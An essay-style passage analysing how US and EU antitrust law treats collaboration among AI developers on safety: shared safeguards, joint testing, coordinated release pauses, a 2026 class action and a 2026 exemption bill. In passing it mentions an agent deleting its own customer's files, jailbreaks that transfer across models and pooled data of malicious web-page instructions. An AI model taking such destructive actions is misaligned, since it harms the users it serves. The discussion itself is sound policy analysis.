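The Supreme Court restated the usual steps of the rule of reason in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The plaintiff first has to show that an agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by letting them offer a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a much less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit.

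*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a case about engineers who banned competitive bidding, limits what companies can argue at the second step. The Court called the engineers' safety defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a defendant cannot argue that its own industry is an exception. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts are also unlikely to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous.

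Companies can still argue that cooperation gives buyers better products. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build a shared collection of malicious instructions found on web pages, and each uses it to train its own agents to resist them. The companies can argue that every agent now withstands more attacks than one company's data would have allowed. A court can weigh that benefit because it goes to buyers and the three companies still compete to sell their products.

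Now suppose the three agree to wait six months before releasing any new model, because they believe racing makes them careless. They may be right, and their motives may be just as good. But their defence is that competition on speed is unsafe, and the engineers made the same argument about a different product. A court might not even consider that defence, because an agreement to hold back products risks being illegal per se.

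In 1986 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a group of Indiana dentists, who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. AI developers would have the same problem if they agreed not to publish comparable safety scores on the grounds that customers would misunderstand them.

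Felstead sees some room for treating AI differently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. I would not give this much weight. In *Alston*, the Court was asked to relax the ordinary test for college sport because of its social aims. It refused, and said such requests belong with Congress.

### The four European conditions

Article 101(3) of the EU treaty exempts an agreement that restricts competition if the companies prove four things:

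1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to that benefit.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The shared collection of malicious instructions should meet all four conditions fairly easily. The six-month wait has a better chance than it would in the United States, because the companies could at least argue that fewer accidents count as progress. They would then have to show that they needed a fixed wait for every model, rather than a delay only for models that failed a test.

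The fourth condition has no exceptions and no equivalent in American law. A pool that ended serious competition in a substantial part of the market would fail it, however many accidents the pool prevented. Showing that members still compete on price and ability might not be enough, because the Commission's reasoning in the diesel case suggests that it would also ask whether they still compete on safety.

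### Whether benefits to bystanders count

American courts give little weight to a safeguard's benefits for people who don't buy the product, unless buyers wanted the safeguard too. Someone who escapes a biological attack because a model refused to help the attacker, for example, may never have bought an AI product. Courts have sometimes interpreted product quality broadly. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities to offer the same financial aid to students whom several of them had admitted. It told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had improved education by making the student body more diverse, though the people who benefited were still the universities' own students.

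European authorities have gone further, though not consistently. Washing machine makers with more than 95% of European sales agreed to stop producing the least efficient models, and the Commission exempted the agreement in a decision published in 2000. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and considered those benefits enough even if individual buyers gained nothing.

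In 2015 the Dutch competition authority took a narrower view of a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It counted the chickens' welfare only as far as shoppers would pay for it. It calculated that shoppers were willing to pay €0.82 more per kilogram but that the chicken would cost €1.46 more, so the plan failed.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors fall between these two cases. They cover environmental and social goals, not AI safety, but the same reasoning could apply to it. Under the guidelines, benefits to the wider public count if the product's buyers largely belong to the group that benefits and their share of the benefits makes up for what they lose.

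Suppose a pool costs European buyers €10 million a year, through higher prices or less reliable products, and prevents €100 million of expected harm to the public. If buyers make up 40% of the people at risk, their share of the benefit is €40 million and the pool passes. If they make up 5%, their share is €5 million and the pool fails, although society is €90 million better off in both cases. An American court would count only what the safeguard is worth to people as buyers, which may be close to nothing for protection against biological weapons.

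Widespread catastrophes fit the European test quite well, because someone who subscribes to ChatGPT is as exposed to an epidemic as anyone else. The test works badly for harm in countries where hardly anyone buys the models. The larger difficulty is that, while the Commission could estimate how much electricity a washing machine uses, nobody can estimate with similar confidence how much a shared safeguard reduces the chance of an attack that has never happened.

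### How much it is worth to spread a safeguard

The earlier example of two labs looking for one safeguard shows how large the gain from spreading it has to be. Let the danger be 1 if neither lab has the safeguard, 0 if both do, and w if only one does. For a pure weakest-link danger, w is 1, because a terrorist will use the unprotected model. For a pure best-shot danger, w is 0.

When the labs compete, the chance that neither finds the safeguard is 0.27 and the chance that exactly one does is 0.50. The expected danger is therefore

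0.27 + 0.50w

In a sharing pool, either both labs have the safeguard or neither does. The expected danger is 0.43 if they set their budgets jointly and 0.62 if they share results but keep separate budgets. The pool with a joint budget is safer than rival labs when w is above about 0.3, while the pool with separate budgets is safer only when w is above about 0.7.

If one unprotected model leaves half the danger in place, as when two equally popular models give bad medical advice, the pool does good only if its members share the cost as well as the results. If one unprotected model leaves nearly all the danger, even a pool with a lot of free riding can be worthwhile. These thresholds depend on the invented profits in the example. When a safeguard was valuable only as a selling point, rivalry was better than pooling for every value of w.

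An authority could ask whether an attacker or an accident would simply move to the next model, even though it could not calculate w for a real danger to one decimal place. The answer is usually yes for a jailbreak that works on most models, and no for an agent that deletes its own customer's files.

### The five forms compared

The same four questions distinguish the forms of pooling better than the label "safety research" does. The table splits two of the five forms, because sharing an accident report is different from sharing a finished safeguard, and a common measurement is different from a common minimum.

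| Form of pooling | Does it touch what members differ on? | Can a member do more alone? | Do independent efforts remain? | Are results open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents, flaws and failed experiments | Very little | Yes | Many | They can be, once developers have fixed the flaw |
| Sharing finished safeguards among members only | Yes | Yes, but rivals get the result | Few, for the most capable models | No |
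| Testing each other's models | Little, if testers keep product plans confidential | Yes | Yes, if each company keeps its own tests | Only if the companies publish |
| Jointly funded research | Depends on the subject | Only if members keep their own teams | Depends on who joins | Depends on the licence |
| Common measurements | No, and they make differences visible | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A common minimum | Only below the minimum | Yes, unless members expect each other to stop there | Yes | Yes, if the companies publish it |
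| Joint limits on release | Yes, what they sell and when | Not by releasing sooner | Only outside the agreement | There may be no results to share |

**Incident data and tests** do well on all four questions. A company gives up little by describing an accident to its rivals, and each company still decides how to respond and can do more than the others. Outsiders with an ordinary account can keep looking for flaws. The gain is large because the same trick often works on several models. The 1969 smog decree let carmakers share similar information, namely basic findings and measurement methods.

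Testing a rival's unreleased model is more useful than testing one already on sale, but the tester also learns what the rival is about to launch. The companies could reduce this risk by limiting access to a small team that has no part in product decisions, or by using an outside evaluator. They should also publish the results after the model is released, so that the company with the worst results remains under pressure to improve.

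**Exclusive pools of finished safeguards** do poorly on nearly every question. Members can no longer gain a lead over each other, and customers of outside developers do not get the protection. The counts for the most capable models suggest that there are few comparable outsiders, so little competitive pressure remains on the members. The companies would also struggle at the third step of the American test, because the plaintiff could point to less restrictive alternatives, such as each developer licensing its safeguards separately for a fee.

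Project Glasswing shows how pooling can disadvantage outsiders. Anthropic formed this group of more than 40 companies in 2026 and gave them exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Writing in *ProMarket*, Madhavi Singh points out that Google could secure its browser with the model while smaller rivals could not, and that CrowdStrike took part while other security firms were left out. She thinks a court could treat the arrangement as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders. Anthropic had good reason to keep such a model from criminals, but members could still share the repairs and lessons widely once the flaws are fixed.

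Opening a pool also removes what is left of its members' commercial reward for finding a safeguard, because they can no longer use it to win customers from outsiders. This hardly matters for accident reports, which earn nobody money. For an expensive safeguard, a paid licence open to everyone is probably better than either a closed pool or free access. For a severe weakest-link danger, I would still accept free access and look for another way to fund the research.

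Whether **jointly funded research** passes depends mostly on members keeping their own teams, which US and EU law treat differently. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government don't have to pay three times the damage they cause. The Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts members' other research. The EU's exemption for research agreements allows members to promise not to work separately in the same field while the joint project lasts, though not afterwards. Such a promise may be sensible for two small firms developing a drug, but among the leading AI developers it would remove the independent check on a shared method while the method is new and most likely to have faults.

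**Common standards** are easy to defend when they only set out how to measure safety. A minimum is also defensible if every member remains free to exceed it. The Commission's competition department relied on that condition when it accepted the German carmakers' specifications for parts. Who writes the standard matters as well. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with their own recruits to vote down plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's claim stand. A standards body funded by three AI developers could favour their methods over a newcomer's less obviously, for instance by requiring a test that only very large companies can afford to run.

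**Joint limits on release** raise a different issue, because the members are restricting what they sell. A pause might help safety research by giving it time to catch up. In the Chicago model of the AI race, developers can all be better off if they move more cautiously together. American law and the safety argument are furthest apart here, because a court will not count a benefit that comes from weaker competition.

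Felstead shows that the legal risk of coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself whether to pause after a model fails a test, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to trust that the others will stop. A contract between the companies would solve that problem but would probably look like a restriction of output. In a middle version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

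The verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also be the best evidence that the companies made an agreement. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, but he calls it the least likely in the near term.

### The search for new guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace them. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). At a later event, reported in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

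RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among the organizations that asked the agencies to address AI safety directly, according to Just Security. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked for a presumption that joint research is lawful when the participants have no more than 25% of the market, as in the EU, with a two-year grace period if their share later exceeds that limit. It also asked the agencies to confirm that they will judge open, non-discriminatory safety standards under the rule of reason.

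The 25% threshold would do little to help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose combined share of any market for the most capable models is surely higher. ICLE also supports its proposal with the finding by Kamien, Muller and Zang that cooperation in research can benefit society. Their results on separate budgets show that the benefit depends on the kind of cooperation, so a rule based only on market share would treat the best and worst arrangements alike.

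Guidance could fix this by distinguishing between the forms of pooling. For example, the agencies could state that they will normally leave exchanges of incident data alone but will look closely at promises to share all future safeguards. The guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department intends to challenge the company's plans. Just Security objects that getting a letter often takes months. Singh replies that the Department answered much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate.

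### What antitrust experts said in November

On 17 November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published answers from a panel of antitrust experts on whether developers who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. The most common view was that they need no exemption but guidance would help. Some thought existing law was enough, and at least one would accept either an exemption or guidance. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gave no totals, so the poll is a rough guide to opinion among the experts the Chamber chose.

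One expert objected to the Chamber's option that existing law can already identify genuine safety cooperation. This expert thought it invited agencies to offset lost competition with benefits unrelated to competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out and which agencies are not equipped to judge. If safety can justify a restriction, so could many other social goals. Another expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not protect the public by themselves.

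The experts mostly disagreed about which legal tool to use. In their published answers, none of them considered whether a pool could weaken its members' own safety work.

### The class action

The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown was filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. Four subscribers brought it on behalf of everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they allege the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

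The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Dario Amodei published his essay that day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to a commitment, because four executives can all say that slower progress would be wise without promising each other anything. Altman's answer, as quoted by the Associated Press, was also partly about a federal framework. Still, public statements can help rivals coordinate.

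The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their objection is close to the first premise of the argument for harm, and their lead lawyer said that leaving safety to private agreements between these companies "could kill us all". But the injury they claim is that subscribers would get less capable products for their money. A victory would discourage joint pauses but do little about a pool that lets safety research decline. The suit could be more useful as a source of evidence, because if it survives long enough, the companies may have to hand over internal documents showing how closely their safety plans depend on each other's.

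### The July 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. It lists six kinds of risk, including theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons, danger to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.

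The bill would create two exemptions from antitrust law for companies addressing these risks. They could exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first notified the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing. To rely on either exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action could serve other purposes.

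A company that receives help under the first exemption could use it only for security against the listed risks and would need internal controls to prevent other uses. This would protect some commercial rivalry but be awkward in practice. For example, if a shared method for keeping models under control also makes them better at following a customer's instructions, the company may have to decide whether it can use the method in its ordinary product.

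*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. The bill's clause on this refers only to exchanges of information and assistance. An agreement to limit release would still have to satisfy the purpose test, which ought to exclude ordinary price fixing. But an agreement to sell a model only to certain customers can look much like a boycott, which may be why the drafters left agreements to limit release out of the clause. The notices would also be confidential, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn that a joint delay was under way.

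The bill has broad support. Its backers include Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). But FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) shows no action on the House version since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass the Schiff and Banks bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

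Political opinion has also turned against exemptions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The July bill is narrower than what those critics describe, though its second exemption would cover many joint slowdowns.

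### A safeguard against lower safety

One provision of the bill would let a court stop companies even after they prove their good faith if the Attorney General shows that their actions are "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in the listed risks. This addresses whether pooling makes AI less safe more directly than anything in the inquiry or the class action. The good faith test deals with companies that use safety as an excuse, but this provision could also apply to well-meaning companies whose actions cause harm.

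Suppose five developers share every safeguard against weapons requests, and within a year each has cut its own team by a third. Every model now has the best existing safeguard, so the risk may well be lower this year, but it may be higher in three years because fewer people are looking for new safeguards. The bill sets no period over which to judge an "overall increase". The Attorney General would have to forecast what the five would have discovered separately, much as the Commission did for Dow and DuPont.

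The provision is also narrow. Only the Attorney General could use it, and only to seek a court order stopping conduct that would otherwise violate antitrust law. It would not apply to a pool that passed the rule of reason, even if the pool made everyone less safe. The listed risks also omit many ordinary failures, such as dangerous medical advice, so the provision would not apply if a pool reduced one listed risk while its members neglected those failures.

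Getting evidence would probably be the hardest part. The bill requires notice to the Justice Department of a joint delay, but not of an exchange of safeguards, where free riding is most likely. An earlier version, which Latta filed as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have sent notices of joint delays to the FTC as well. Neither version would make companies report how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety before and after they begin sharing. Without those figures, the Attorney General could easily miss a decline in safety research until an accident revealed it.
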